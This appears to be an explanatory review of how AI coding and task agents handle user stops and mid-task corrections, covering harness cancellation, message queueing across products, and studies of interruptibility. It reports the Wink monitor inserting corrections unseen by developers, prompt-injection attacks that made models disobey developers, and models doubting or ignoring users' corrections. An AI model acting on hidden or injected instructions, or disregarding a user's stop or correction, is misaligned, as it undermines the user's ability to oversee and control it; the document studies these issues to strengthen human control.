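Wink, a monitoring system at Meta, comes closest to everyday use. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) ran it alongside a coding agent that thousands of the company's developers used. At regular intervals, a language model checked for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the developer's request. If it found one, Wink added advice to the agent's conversation, where the developer couldn't see it.

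Another language model judged that, after a single correction, the agent stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress in 91% of cases. Some of these agents would have recovered anyway, so a separate comparison gives a better idea of how much the corrections helped. Wink found problems in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and 15.1% when it corrected the agent, a reduction of about a fifth.

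In a 15-day trial that used Wink for half the traffic, developers intervened 4.2% less per session with Wink, and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens. Nanda and colleagues count the drop in interventions as a benefit because developers had less to correct. But developers might also intervene less because the agent looked more orderly while still making mistakes. The trial didn't measure whether developers caught the remaining errors.

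Hidden corrections also make the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. If the dinner agent removes a colleague from the invitation, the organiser can't tell whether it found new information or followed a watcher's mistaken advice. AgentTether, Cadence and PAUSE can all insert guidance as a user message, so the agent may receive an instruction in the user's role that the user never wrote. A product could label these messages and list them in the log, with the reason for each and a way to reverse it. It wouldn't need to alert the user to every correction.

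Researchers could test whether this helps by giving people the same agent and watcher, but varying whether the watcher makes hidden corrections, makes visible corrections or sends alerts. They could plant errors that the watcher misses and sound steps that it wrongly corrects. They could then measure how many of each people notice, how often people restore the sound work, and whether they can explain afterwards what the agent did.

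## What happens in the system when a user stops or redirects an agent?

A stop goes to the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools. The harness can act on it almost at once, whatever the model is doing. A correction has to reach the model, which reads new text only when the harness next queries it, so a correction sometimes waits for minutes. If the user types "stop" into the chat, the harness usually treats it as a correction.

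### From the key press to the halt

Suppose the organiser of the team dinner presses the stop key at 1:20, while the email tool is sending the invitation. Products differ in the details, but the harness has to do roughly the following:

1. It receives the request to cancel. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build on Codex, gives this its own type of request, separate from the one that carries a correction.
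2. If the model is writing, the harness cuts it off. A tool request that the model has only half written never runs.
3. If a tool is running, the harness ends it, lets it finish or leaves it running in the background.
4. It records what happened, so that the model can read about it later.
5. It closes the turn and hands control back. Codex marks such a turn "interrupted", which distinguishes it from one that finished or failed.

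The third step, stopping a tool, is harder than cutting off a model. A model's text has no effect until the harness acts on it, but a tool is a separate program. A command on the user's computer may have started other programs that can keep running after it ends. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's interactive mode, stopping a background task on macOS or Linux also stops programs that have detached themselves from it. Tools on someone else's server are harder to control. The harness can stop waiting for the email service to reply, but the service may already have the request and carry it out.

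Ending a tool immediately isn't always best. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, a file write that has already begun runs to completion after a stop, and the agent abandons the rest of its planned changes. GitHub explains in its guide to cancelling operations that a write cut off halfway could corrupt the file. But if an email tool is sending the wrong invitation to a list of colleagues, the harness should end it as soon as it can so that fewer people receive it.

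Some work can also continue after a stop. Codex has a separate, experimental request to end background commands, which suggests that interrupting a turn can leave them running. When a command in Claude Code reaches its time limit, the harness normally moves it to the background instead of ending it. In Copilot CLI, pressing Escape twice cancels the running shell command. If there is none, it cancels the current response, and if there is no response either, it cancels any background agents. A user who wants to end all three may have to do this several times.

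### What should the agent remember about a stop?

If the harness throws away everything from the interrupted step, the model begins the next turn with no record of it. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Alibaba for building agents. The framework keeps this record and treats an interruption as an event for the agent to observe, as well as a signal to halt.

AgentScope uses a cancellation feature of the programming language Python. The user's signal interrupts the agent's loop and passes control to a function that developers write to handle interruptions. This function can send a fixed reply or have the model write one based on what the agent was doing. The framework can save the model's unfinished text in the agent's memory, with a note that the user interrupted it. If a tool was reporting results as it ran, AgentScope keeps the results so far and adds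 a notice that the tool was interrupted.

If the dinner agent is emailing 12 colleagues one at a time and the organiser stops it after the fifth confirmation, AgentScope's approach would leave five confirmations and the notice in the agent's memory. When the organiser then asks for a barbecue, the model has the information it needs to send those five people a correction and the other seven a first invitation. It might write to all 12 as though nothing had happened if the confirmations were missing, or assume that the team has only five members if the notice were missing.

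This works less well for a tool that reports only when it has finished, because there are no partial results to save. Even in the example, a sixth email might have gone out just before the tool could confirm it. The record should therefore mark actions whose outcome is unknown, and the agent should check those before repeating them, perhaps by looking in the sent folder.

Python's cancellation normally takes effect when the running code next pauses to wait for something, such as a reply from a server. A stop key therefore can't interrupt a long calculation until the code reaches such a pause. A harness can get around this by running the calculation in a separate process, which the operating system can end by force.

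### Why can a correction take minutes to arrive?

A correction enters the conversation at the next step boundary, so it must wait for any tool already running. If the agent is running several tools at once, the correction usually waits for the slowest. AgentScope, for example, can run tools in parallel and then gather their results for the next step.

One slow step can dominate the waiting time. Suppose a user is equally likely to send a correction at any moment. The chance that it arrives during a particular step is proportional to how long the step lasts, and it then has to wait for half of that step on average. Over a whole turn:

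average wait = sum of each step's length squared ÷ (2 × total length)

If a turn has nine five-second steps and one five-minute step, the average wait is about 131 seconds (90,225 ÷ 690). If the same work were split into ten equal steps, the average wait would be about 17 seconds. Developers can therefore make an agent much easier to steer by splitting up its longest tool calls, even if the work takes just as long.

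In Claude Code, a user can avoid the wait by pressing Ctrl+Enter while a message is waiting. The harness then moves the running command to the background, where it continues, and the model reads the message in the same turn. If the command can't run in the background, or if the model is only writing a response, the harness interrupts the turn and sends the message next. Moving the command to the background is useful when it's a slow test that will be needed anyway. It would be a mistake if the user objects to the command itself, because the command would keep deleting files or sending emails, for example, while the model reads the message.

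A correction can also arrive too late for the turn it was meant for. If the organiser sends "make it outdoors" at 2:04, the agent may report success at 2:05 without querying the model again. GitHub's toolkit for building agents then moves the message to the front of the queue, where it starts a new turn. Codex requires each correction to specify the turn it belongs to, and rejects it if that turn is no longer active. The application then has to tell the user or resend the message as a new request.

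GitHub's approach saves the user from retyping the message, but a correction that arrives late can take on a different meaning. "Use the cheaper one" is clear while the agent is comparing two venues. It could refer to something else if it starts a new turn after the agent has moved on to choosing a caterer. A rejected message takes more effort to handle, but rejecting it prevents an instruction about one task from silently being applied to another.

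### Has the model received the message yet?

If the organiser sends the correction at 1:20 and the agent's next visible action is a search for restaurants, the harness may not have delivered the message yet, or the model may have requested the search before the message arrived. The model may also have read the message and misunderstood it. In the first two cases the organiser can wait, unless the agent is about to do something serious. In the third, waiting makes things worse. A chat window that only displays the message under the earlier ones doesn't help the organiser tell these cases apart.

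Claude Code shows messages in gray until the model starts responding to them. The command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has a tray that labels a waiting message as a steer or shows how many messages are queued. In both products, users can withdraw a message while it is waiting, so the display also shows whether they still can.

In its guide to steering and queueing, GitHub advises developers to display the number of queued messages and to show when a correction arrived too late for the current turn and joined the queue. The guide's sample code doesn't fully follow this advice. It adds each correction to a list of pending messages and clears the list only when the agent becomes idle. An interface built on that list would still show a correction as pending several minutes after the model had read it.

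A better display would show what is delaying the user's message ("waiting for the email tool, 20 seconds so far") and change when the harness includes the message in a query to the model. The harness can record both facts without relying on the model. It can't record whether the model has understood the correction, so the new label should be something like "delivered", and the user should judge whether the model understood by what the agent does next.

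A user who isn't sure whether to intervene may be able to check on the agent while it works, for example by asking Claude Code a side question such as "has the invitation gone out?" The question goes to the model as a separate request, and the model answers from the conversation so far, without using any tools. Neither the question nor the answer enters the main conversation. The answer can't include anything that a running tool hasn't reported yet.

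### What do the keys do in current products?

The same key can steer the agent in one product and queue the message in another. The table covers messages typed while the agent is busy. It draws on documentation from May 2026 for Codex, from June and July for Copilot, and from November for Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Product | What Enter does | Another option |
|---|---|---|
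| Copilot CLI | Steers the current turn | Ctrl+Enter or Ctrl+Q queues the message |
| Codex CLI | Steers the current turn | Tab queues the message |
| Claude Code | Delivers the message once the running tools finish | Ctrl+Enter sends it without waiting |
| Cursor's editor | Queues the message | Ctrl+Enter sends it straight away |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Steers at the next safe boundary | A second Enter interrupts the turn |

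A user in a hurry will probably press Enter, so what Enter does by default matters most. In Cursor's editor, typing "make it outdoors" and pressing Enter would hold the message until the end of the turn. In Codex CLI, the same message would join the current turn by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Cursor's own products also differ. On its website for running agents, pressing Enter twice delivers a correction at the next tool call without interrupting anything, but in its command-line agent the second press ends the turn.

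The products also differ in what a stop does to messages that are already waiting. Suppose the organiser has queued three messages and then wants the agent to halt:

- In Copilot CLI, as of September 2026, each press of Ctrl+C removes one queued message, and only the fourth press cancels the work. GitHub's June version of the same guide described a single press that cancelled the work and cleared the queue.
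- In Claude Code, Escape ends the turn at once, but Anthropic notes that the harness then sends any queued messages. The agent starts working again.
- In Kiro, cancelling while a correction is waiting sends that correction as a new request.

Claude Code's and Kiro's behaviour suits users who want the agent to drop one task and start another. Copilot lets users take back a message without interrupting the work in progress. But a user who has just seen the agent emailing the wrong people wants it to do nothing for a moment. That requires a stop control that works on the first press and holds the queue until the user decides what to do with it.

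If a permission request is open in Copilot CLI, pressing Escape refuses only that action, and the agent carries on without it. A user who meant to end the whole turn would have to notice that the agent was still running.

### Does Copilot CLI still have a queue?

In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot CLI users could steer the agent or queue further instructions while it was working. Its help page on steering still described both options in April. By June, the page said there was "no separate instruction queue" and that anything typed while the agent was thinking counted as steering.

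Other parts of the documentation contradict this. The June guide to cancelling explained how to clear queued prompts, and GitHub's July list of shortcuts included keys for queueing a message. The September guide to cancelling still mentioned the queue. Most likely, the queue remained available and the steering page was wrong or described only what Enter does. A user who read only that page would have had no reason to look for the queue.

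A product that really had no queue would be simpler to use. Users wouldn't have to choose between two ways of sending a message, and pressing the wrong key could never leave an urgent correction waiting behind other requests.

The drawback is that every afterthought would enter the task in progress. If the organiser typed "ask everyone about allergies" while the agent was looking for a venue, it might write to the team before it had chosen one. The organiser could write "when you've finished, ask everyone about allergies", but the model would then have to remember the instruction and recognise the right moment, whereas a queue would automatically hold the message until the agent had finished. GitHub's guide for developers also warns that several corrections in quick succession can make the agent's work worse.

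### Could a model read a correction while it is writing?

Corrections have to wait partly because current models work with a single sequence of text, so they can't read a new message while they are writing. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models that can read and write at the same time.

Each role has its own stream of text. There might be one for the user's words, one for the model's reasoning and another for its reply. The streams are like columns in a table. In each pass, the model takes in the next token from every input column and writes the next token in every output column, leaving a cell empty when there is nothing to add. Each new token can depend on all the earlier rows in every column. The following invented example shows how this might help with the dinner:

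| Pass | User | Reasoning | Tool request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | make | restaurant | book |
| 2 | it | has | table |
| 3 | outdoors | space | for |
| 4 | | but | |
| 5 | | outdoors | |

The model reads "outdoors" in pass 3 and can abandon the half-written booking request in pass 4. An ordinary model would finish writing the request first, and the harness would probably make the booking before delivering the correction.

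Few conversations with overlapping speakers exist in this form, so Su and colleagues used other language models to create training examples. In one method, a model wrote the conversation as a table, row by row, so that no column could draw on words that hadn't appeared yet. In another, a model converted existing text into streams, and a checking model discarded examples whose replies used information the user hadn't yet given.

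The trained models could start answering before the question was complete. In eight comparisons across mathematics, logic and reading comprehension, their delays were 17% to 47% shorter than those of models trained on the usual format. Their accuracy was higher in half the comparisons and at most about one percentage point lower in the rest. Su and colleagues also trained a model with eight internal streams for different kinds of reasoning. In 44% of test scenarios, those streams contained a relevant concern that was missing from the visible answer, compared with 6% for the original model. A user who could read the streams might spot a problem earlier.

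None of this shows how well the models handle being interrupted. In the speed tests, the incoming text was the rest of the question, not a change of mind. In the paper's example of an interruption, the model interrupts the user, who is describing how they mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. The main experiments don't measure how quickly a model changes course after a correction, or whether it keeps any work that is still useful. The models were also fairly small. The largest had 27 billion parameters and learned the format from fewer than 4,000 conversations.

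Reading while writing would also not stop a tool that is already running. The model could learn of the correction at 1:20 instead of 1:30, but the harness would still have to cancel the email tool.

### Why shouldn't a stop depend on the model?

When a user types "stop" as an ordinary message, the agent may keep working even if it isn't resisting the user. For the agent to halt, the harness first has to deliver the message, which may mean waiting for the tool the user wants to end. The model then has to interpret the message correctly. "Stop" could mean the whole task or only the emails, and a model trying to be helpful might cancel the invitation and carry on with the restaurant. Finally, the model has to finish its response without requesting another tool.

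Giving the model a rule at the start, such as "never send anything after I say stop", doesn't solve the problem. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. Users could then be relying on a rule the model no longer has.

Planted text can also interfere with the user's instructions. Su and colleagues tested small models against hidden instructions meant to make them disobey the developer. On one benchmark, these attacks succeeded about 81% of the time against an ordinary version of one model and about 42% of the time against the multi-stream version, even though the researchers had not trained either version to resist attacks. A stop command that failed 42% of the time under such attacks would not be a reliable safeguard.

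A stop handled by the harness avoids these problems. The harness should first refuse all new tool requests, because that immediately limits what the agent can do, even if the model takes a few more seconds to stop writing. It can then cut off the model and deal with the tools that are still running. The harness should also enforce changes to permissions. In Codex, a correction sent during a turn can't change which files and services the agent may use, so "Stay out of the finance folder" is only a request to the model. To enforce it, the user has to interrupt the turn and start another with tighter restrictions.

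The harness can also fail. If it accepts new input only after the current tool has finished, and has no separate route for a stop, a command that hangs will prevent the user from stopping or redirecting the agent. The user therefore needs a way to halt the agent from outside, for example by having the operating system end the harness and everything it started. If the agent runs on a remote server, closing the window may not stop it, so the user needs a control that reaches the server. If none of these methods works, the user can revoke the agent's access to their email account.

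Similarly, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a comparable procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but the requirement would not normally apply to an agent that organises dinners. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

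The article doesn't specify how the stop should work inside the system, but "safe state" allows for cases like Copilot's file write, where finishing a small operation does less harm than cutting it off. For the dinner agent, a safe state would mean that no new action can start and the organiser can see who has already received the invitation.

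## How well do models take in a correction partway through?

A correction may not change the result even if it reaches the model in time. In experiments, models have treated corrections as doubtful, acknowledged them without acting on them, and kept using details that the user had withdrawn. Recent models usually handle one or two clear revisions sent between turns. They do much worse when many changes accumulate, or when a change conflicts with work they have already done.

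### Cutting into the reasoning

Wu and colleagues, who named the "frozen world" assumption, tested the most abrupt kind of interruption in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They first let a model solve a problem undisturbed and saved its reasoning. They then cut that reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, added some text at the cut, and had the model continue from there. The added text did one of three things:

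- forced an answer, by closing the reasoning section so that the model had to move on to its reply
- asked for speed, while leaving the model free to go on reasoning
- supplied an update that changed the problem

The problems included school arithmetic, programming and the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, three fairly small models that anyone can download.

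The researchers created the updates by altering existing problems and writing messages that restored the originals. One original problem asks for the greatest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length. The altered version makes the equal sides 10 units long, requires the third side to be a prime number, and asks for the least perimeter. A model that ignores the update should answer 22, and one that applies it should answer 31.

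A model might also recognise a well-known problem and recall its original answer without using the update. To check, Wu and colleagues gave models the altered problems with no update. The models almost never gave the original answers, so memory can't explain much of their success.

### What happens when the user is in a hurry?

When models were forced to answer early, their answers were generally better the more reasoning they had already done, so a user who cuts a model off halfway usually benefits from the work so far. But on harder problems, models cut off early sometimes kept reasoning in the space meant for their reply, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. This made answers up to ten times as long as usual, so a user who wanted an immediate answer would have had to wait. In one programming task, the model filled its program with comments in which it tried one condition after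 another and wrote "I'm stuck".

The researchers also wrote the opening of the answer themselves, so that the model had to fill in a result immediately. In mathematics, this made the answers shorter but less accurate. A very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave its answer first and then reasoned about it. In one puzzle about ages, it answered 12, then wrote out an explanation and arrived at the correct answer, 24.

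A request for speed can cause a different failure, which Wu and colleagues call panic. The model stops reasoning almost at once and gives a worse answer. They counted a case as panic if the model stopped reasoning before using 1% of the space it had left. On the harder tasks, accuracy fell by up to 30%. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B panicked on the AIME problems.

| Reasoning completed when the request arrived | Share of attempts with panic |
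|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 18.8% |
| 70% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 4.6% |

This definition counts abrupt stops, even though a model that has nearly finished may be right to stop. Still, it matched human judgement in 90% of the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand.

In one example, a model had little left to do when it was interrupted and asked to hurry, but it still got the answer wrong. The problem asked for the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. The model had already correctly counted 115 winning draws, only one of which won the grand prize. After the request to hurry, it wrote the chance as 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 115.

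A larger model doesn't necessarily help. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the smaller version, although it leaked less reasoning into its answers. A request for speed can also come too late. At the 90% mark, it sometimes made the output longer than it would have been uninterrupted, because the model used extra words to consider the request.

### Why would a model doubt the user?

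Updates reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they arrived late in the reasoning. By then the model has written a long argument based on details that the update contradicts.

Wu and colleagues found that models often questioned whether the update was right and carried on with the original problem. They call this self-doubt, although the model is doubting the user's message. In one programming problem, a jury scores each band from 0 to y, and the update corrects the range to 1 to y. The model had been instructed to expect updates in exactly this format, but it noticed the conflict, went back to the original wording, and wavered between the two ranges.

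The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% mark to self-doubt, though GPT-OSS showed very little of it. GPT-5 labelled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50.

Interrupting Qwen3-8B at the end of a paragraph of mathematical reasoning produced the same pattern of results as interrupting it partway through. Waiting for a step boundary protects a running tool, but there is no sign here that a natural pause makes an update easier for the model to use.

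### Can one sentence fix it?

Wu and colleagues tried a simple fix: they followed the update with a short passage written in the model's own voice. The passage included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." It ended by introducing a revised line of reasoning, so the model continued from text in which it had already accepted the change.

This closed the gap on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only narrowed it on the AIME and programming problems, and Qwen3 remained unreliable at programming. A reworded version of the passage worked about as well, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter.

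The harness wrote the sentence, and the model hasn't verified it. The sentence is only as trustworthy as the harness's information about where the message came from. If the user typed the correction into the application, the claim is reasonable. If a harness attached the same assurance to text from a web page or an email, it would help an attacker's planted instructions look like the user's. The harness shouldn't attach it to advice from a monitoring program either.

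Some doubt is also useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) interfered with models' reasoning partway through and measured whether they still reached the right answer. It recommends "preserving appropriate doubt" as a goal for training, since a model that accepted everything in its own reasoning could not recover from a bad insertion. An agent can sensibly accept the user's word on what they want and check claims about the world. The dinner agent has no reason to question whether the organiser wants to be outdoors, but if the organiser says everyone is free on Friday and the calendars show otherwise, the agent should say so.

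### Inside the reasoning or in a new message?

Most products send a correction to the model as a user message. Wu and colleagues compared this with putting the correction inside the model's reasoning, with and without the added passage. Putting it in the reasoning with the passage worked best, a new user message did slightly worse, and putting it in the reasoning without the passage did worst.

In the first comparison, the correction in the reasoning included the assurance and the one in the user message didn't, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning is a better place for a correction. When neither version had the assurance, the user message did better. Some of the models struggled to produce the right format after a new message, so the researchers accepted correct answers in any format. For a product, a user message is a reasonable choice, and it leaves a clear record of who wrote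 what.

These experiments used one clear update per problem and no tools. They relied mainly on downloadable models, because commercial services don't let outsiders edit a model's hidden reasoning. To test a commercial model, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and told it to write its reasoning in its answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was much less capable in this mode, so the result is weak evidence about its normal behaviour.

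A harness that delivers messages only between steps never interrupts a model's reasoning like this. The results may matter more if products begin to deliver messages while a model is reasoning. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for existing models to think, take in new text and write at the same time, without further training.

### InterruptBench: corrections during web tasks

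An agent corrected partway through a task on a website has to change what it has done there as well as its answer, since it may have filled in forms, opened pages or applied filters that no longer suit the request. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests this with 165 tasks on five kinds of site: a forum, a shop, a shop's management system, a map and a site for sharing code.

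Each task has three altered versions. In an addition, the first request lacks a detail that the user supplies later. In a revision, the user corrects a wrong detail, and in a retraction, the user withdraws an unnecessary one. Every version ends with the original request, so the original automatic checks can still score the result.

The agent first carried out the altered request without interruption, which showed how many actions it took. The researchers then replayed that run and sent the update 60% of the way through. An agent that had taken ten actions would receive it after the sixth. They measured success within a limited number of further actions:

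success within k actions = tasks completed within k actions of the update ÷ all tasks

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, completed about 50% of the addition tasks within ten actions of the update and 55% within thirty. Most of the runs that succeeded did so quickly, and letting the agent continue for longer rarely led the others to succeed.

The table compares it with the weakest model, Mistral Large 3. The percentages follow from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs.

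| Type of update | Opus 4.5 without it | Opus 4.5 with it | Mistral Large 3 without it | Mistral Large 3 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Scores in the columns without the update are low because the agent was working on a request that was incomplete or wrong. They show that the updates mattered and that Opus used them far more often than Mistral did. They don't show how much harm the interruption did. Measuring that would require the agents to also attempt each task with the full, correct request from the start, and the paper reports no such test. Some of the tasks that Opus failed may have been too hard for it even without the interruption.

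The same problem affects the tests with several updates. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no updates to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral's rose from 3% to 14%. Each message supplied something the agent needed to succeed, so these increases don't mean that interrupting an agent three times improves its work.

Opus scored 42% after all three updates, compared with 52% to 55% after the single update in the earlier tests. In both cases it eventually had all the information it needed for the same 165 tasks. This suggests that spreading the information over several messages makes it harder to use, although the altered requests differed between the tests.

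### Did the agents adapt, or just write more?

Zou and colleagues also compared each interrupted run with the run that received no update. The table shows the average change for additions, grouped by what happened to the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model from the same family as Opus.

| Outcome | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded only with the update | 70 tasks: 2.2 fewer actions, 93 fewer tokens | 52 tasks: 2.3 fewer actions, 331 more tokens |
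| Succeeded both times | 21 tasks: 1.9 fewer actions, 159 more tokens | 11 tasks: 1.7 fewer actions, 188 fewer tokens |
| Failed both times | 73 tasks: 0.4 more actions, 351 more tokens | 99 tasks: 1.1 more actions, 2,624 more tokens |
| Succeeded only without the update | 1 task: no change in actions, 312 more tokens | 3 tasks: 6.7 more actions, 1,808 more tokens |

When the update led to success, both models took fewer actions than in the original run, which would have been hard to do if they had started over each time. Haiku wrote much more on the tasks it still failed after the update, so writing a lot after a correction isn't a sign that the agent is taking it in. The paper's discussion attributes Haiku's 6.7 extra actions to the tasks that the update turned from failure to success, but its table shows that they came from the three tasks that the update turned from success to failure.

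Zou and colleagues also tested interruptions at different points in the run. Opus did better with late updates, succeeding 57% of the time when the update came 80% of the way through and 47% when it came 20% of the way through. Wu and colleagues' models did worse with late updates. Web agents may benefit more from their earlier work, since the pages they have found can still be useful. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse when the update comes late, but their figures for Haiku and another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, are identical for every website at three of the four positions. At least one set is probably a copying error, which weakens that conclusion.

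### The old starting point was still in the form

One of the map tasks shows how an agent can accept a correction and still get the answer wrong. The user asks the agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the journey should start from Randyland, an art museum elsewhere in the city.

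In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the "From" field, so the map still shows the route from downtown and the agent reports the difference between the old times. In the successful run, it replaces the starting point and has the site recalculate both routes before reporting the difference.

The conversation contains the right starting point in both runs, so to tell them apart reliably, a user would need to check the form rather than ask the agent whether it has understood. After a correction, an interface should therefore show the user the fields or files that the change ought to affect. If the dinner agent replies that the event will be outdoors while its booking form still names a restaurant, the organiser needs to see the form before the agent submits it.

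### How much of the trouble comes from the interruption?

Voice assistants offer a more direct comparison, because people often talk over them. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four voice models on 48 conversations, with and without an interruption while the assistant was speaking. The models failed 92 times with the interruptions and still failed 55 times without them, a 40% drop.

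The interrupted assistants went wrong in three main ways:

- They acknowledged the new information but didn't use it. One assistant accepted that the user wanted to avoid caffeine, then recommended a drink that contained it.
- They lost an earlier instruction. After a second interruption, one assistant stopped giving times in two time zones.
- They dealt with the interruption and dropped the original task. When a user added a request to a comparison of regulations, the assistant abandoned the comparison.

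The first failure resembles the map example. The other two would matter just as much to the dinner's organiser, who might end up with an outdoor event on the wrong day, or receive an answer about allergies but no invitation.

No model passed more than half of the full benchmark. This result probably overstates how often models mishandle ordinary interruptions, because Modi and colleagues selected exchanges in which a model had already failed and then gave them to the other models. If the 48 conversations were selected the same way, chance would also explain part of the improvement without interruptions, since some failures would not recur on a second attempt.

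A user can also correct an agent by changing the work directly. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tested nine models on 200 software repairs while a simulated user edited the code. By default, the user made three edits per task, each to code the agent was using, and sent a message with each one. The edits created problems that the agent could still repair if it noticed them. The success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points overall, and by as much as 16.5.

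Further tests in *SWE-Touch* traced the drop to the edits rather than the messages. The agents apparently handled the messages but failed to reconcile their work with the changed files. Designers in Son and colleagues' study had a similar problem in Figma, where the agent sometimes reversed their edits. A harness can help by listing the changed files for the model and having it rerun the relevant tests.

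### Have newer models improved?

Tests of more recent models have mostly had the user change their mind between turns. This is easier to test than a correction during a turn and removes the problem of timing, but it still shows whether a model can stop following an old request.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned ordinary test problems into conversations that ended with the same request. The user might reveal a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates.

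| Kind of problem | Full request at once | Two revisions | Two switches of task | Two of each kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 97% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Search | 65% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Two revisions made little difference. The apparent improvement in software repair was two tasks out of 50. Switching tasks was harder in mathematics and database work, perhaps because the model had to discard more of the conversation while keeping the details that still applied. By this measure, "make it outdoors" should be a fairly easy correction for a recent model, at least before the agent has sent anything.

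Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found far larger losses when users made many more changes. Their simulated users replaced details and withdrew conditions over conversations that averaged 13 turns at the easiest level and 37 at the hardest. The test included a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change whether the answer counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it received the final request directly, 34% after the easiest conversations and 18% after the hardest. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 38% and then 22%.

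The length of the conversation explains only a small part of this drop. In a comparison that also gave partial credit, the average score was 0.78 for a single request, 0.73 for a long conversation in which nothing changed, and 0.47 for an equally long one with changes. This test is closer to adjusting a project all afternoon, whereas Tack and colleagues' test is closer to revising a request once or twice.

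Both groups tried to reduce errors by restating what the user currently wanted. In Tack and colleagues' database test, repeating the full current request at each turn raised GPT-5.5's success after task switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single request. Zhang and colleagues had a second model keep a list of current requirements and remove outdated ones, along with any conclusions based on them, which raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to only 0.55, so the old conversation still caused errors even when the model had the correct requirements. Ordinary summaries of the conversation barely helped, because a summary can keep an old detail alongside its replacement.

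A user can apply the same idea by hand. "An outdoor barbecue for the team on Thursday evening, with no restaurant booking" takes longer to type than "make it outdoors", but the agent doesn't have to work out which parts of the first request still apply.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recreated 109 tasks from real programming sessions, with a simulated user who could comment after each turn. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. They may have needed fewer because they made fewer mistakes, so the result doesn't show that they took in each correction better.

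The most recent evidence on long runs is encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per run. Between 96% and 100% of their work served the task, which included any changes approved during the run. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end, mostly because it was working on additions approved after it wrote the plan. The benchmark didn't test whether agents would drop part of a goal when a user unexpectedly withdrew it.

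## What does an interruption cost?

An interruption usually wastes only a few cents' worth of computing. The larger losses come from repeating finished work and from repairing what the agent has already done in the outside world. If the organiser of the team dinner steps in after the invitation has gone out, the costs could include:

- text the model has written that nobody will use
- processing the conversation again with the correction added
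- the time the organiser spends waiting for new work
- finished steps that the agent throws away, such as the draft
- repairs outside the conversation, such as a second email to the team

The organiser also spends some attention on stepping in, and the model may write extra reasoning while it works out what the correction changes.

### How much does it cost to read the conversation again?

The harness sends the model the whole conversation at every step. To avoid processing the same text each time, providers use caching. They store the results for the opening of a conversation and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million tokens for output, $5 for writing new text to the cache and 20 cents for reading from it.

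Suppose a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, and the user stops the model after it has written 2,000 tokens of a wrong answer:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The 2,000 discarded tokens | 4 cents |
| Reading the conversation from the cache | 2 cents |
| Processing and storing it again if the cache has expired | 50 cents |

The next step would have cost those 2 cents anyway, so a quick correction adds little beyond the cost of the discarded text. A slow correction can cost more because the cache lasts five minutes by default, and Anthropic counts from the start of the request, not the end of the response. If the model has been writing for four minutes when the user stops it, the user has about a minute to send a correction before the cache expires. Someone who stops the agent and then asks a colleague what the team wants will probably pay the 50 cents and wait longer for the agent's reply.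 Developers can choose a one-hour cache instead, which raises the price of storing new text to $8 per million tokens.

The cost also depends on where the correction is made. If the harness adds a message at the end, the provider can reuse the cache for all the earlier text. If the harness changed "indoor" to "outdoor" in the original request and kept the rest of the conversation, the provider would have to process everything after that word again. Changing the list of tools invalidates the whole cache. An operator who wants to stop the agent from sending email can therefore save money by having the harness leave the email tool on the list and refuse any calls to it.

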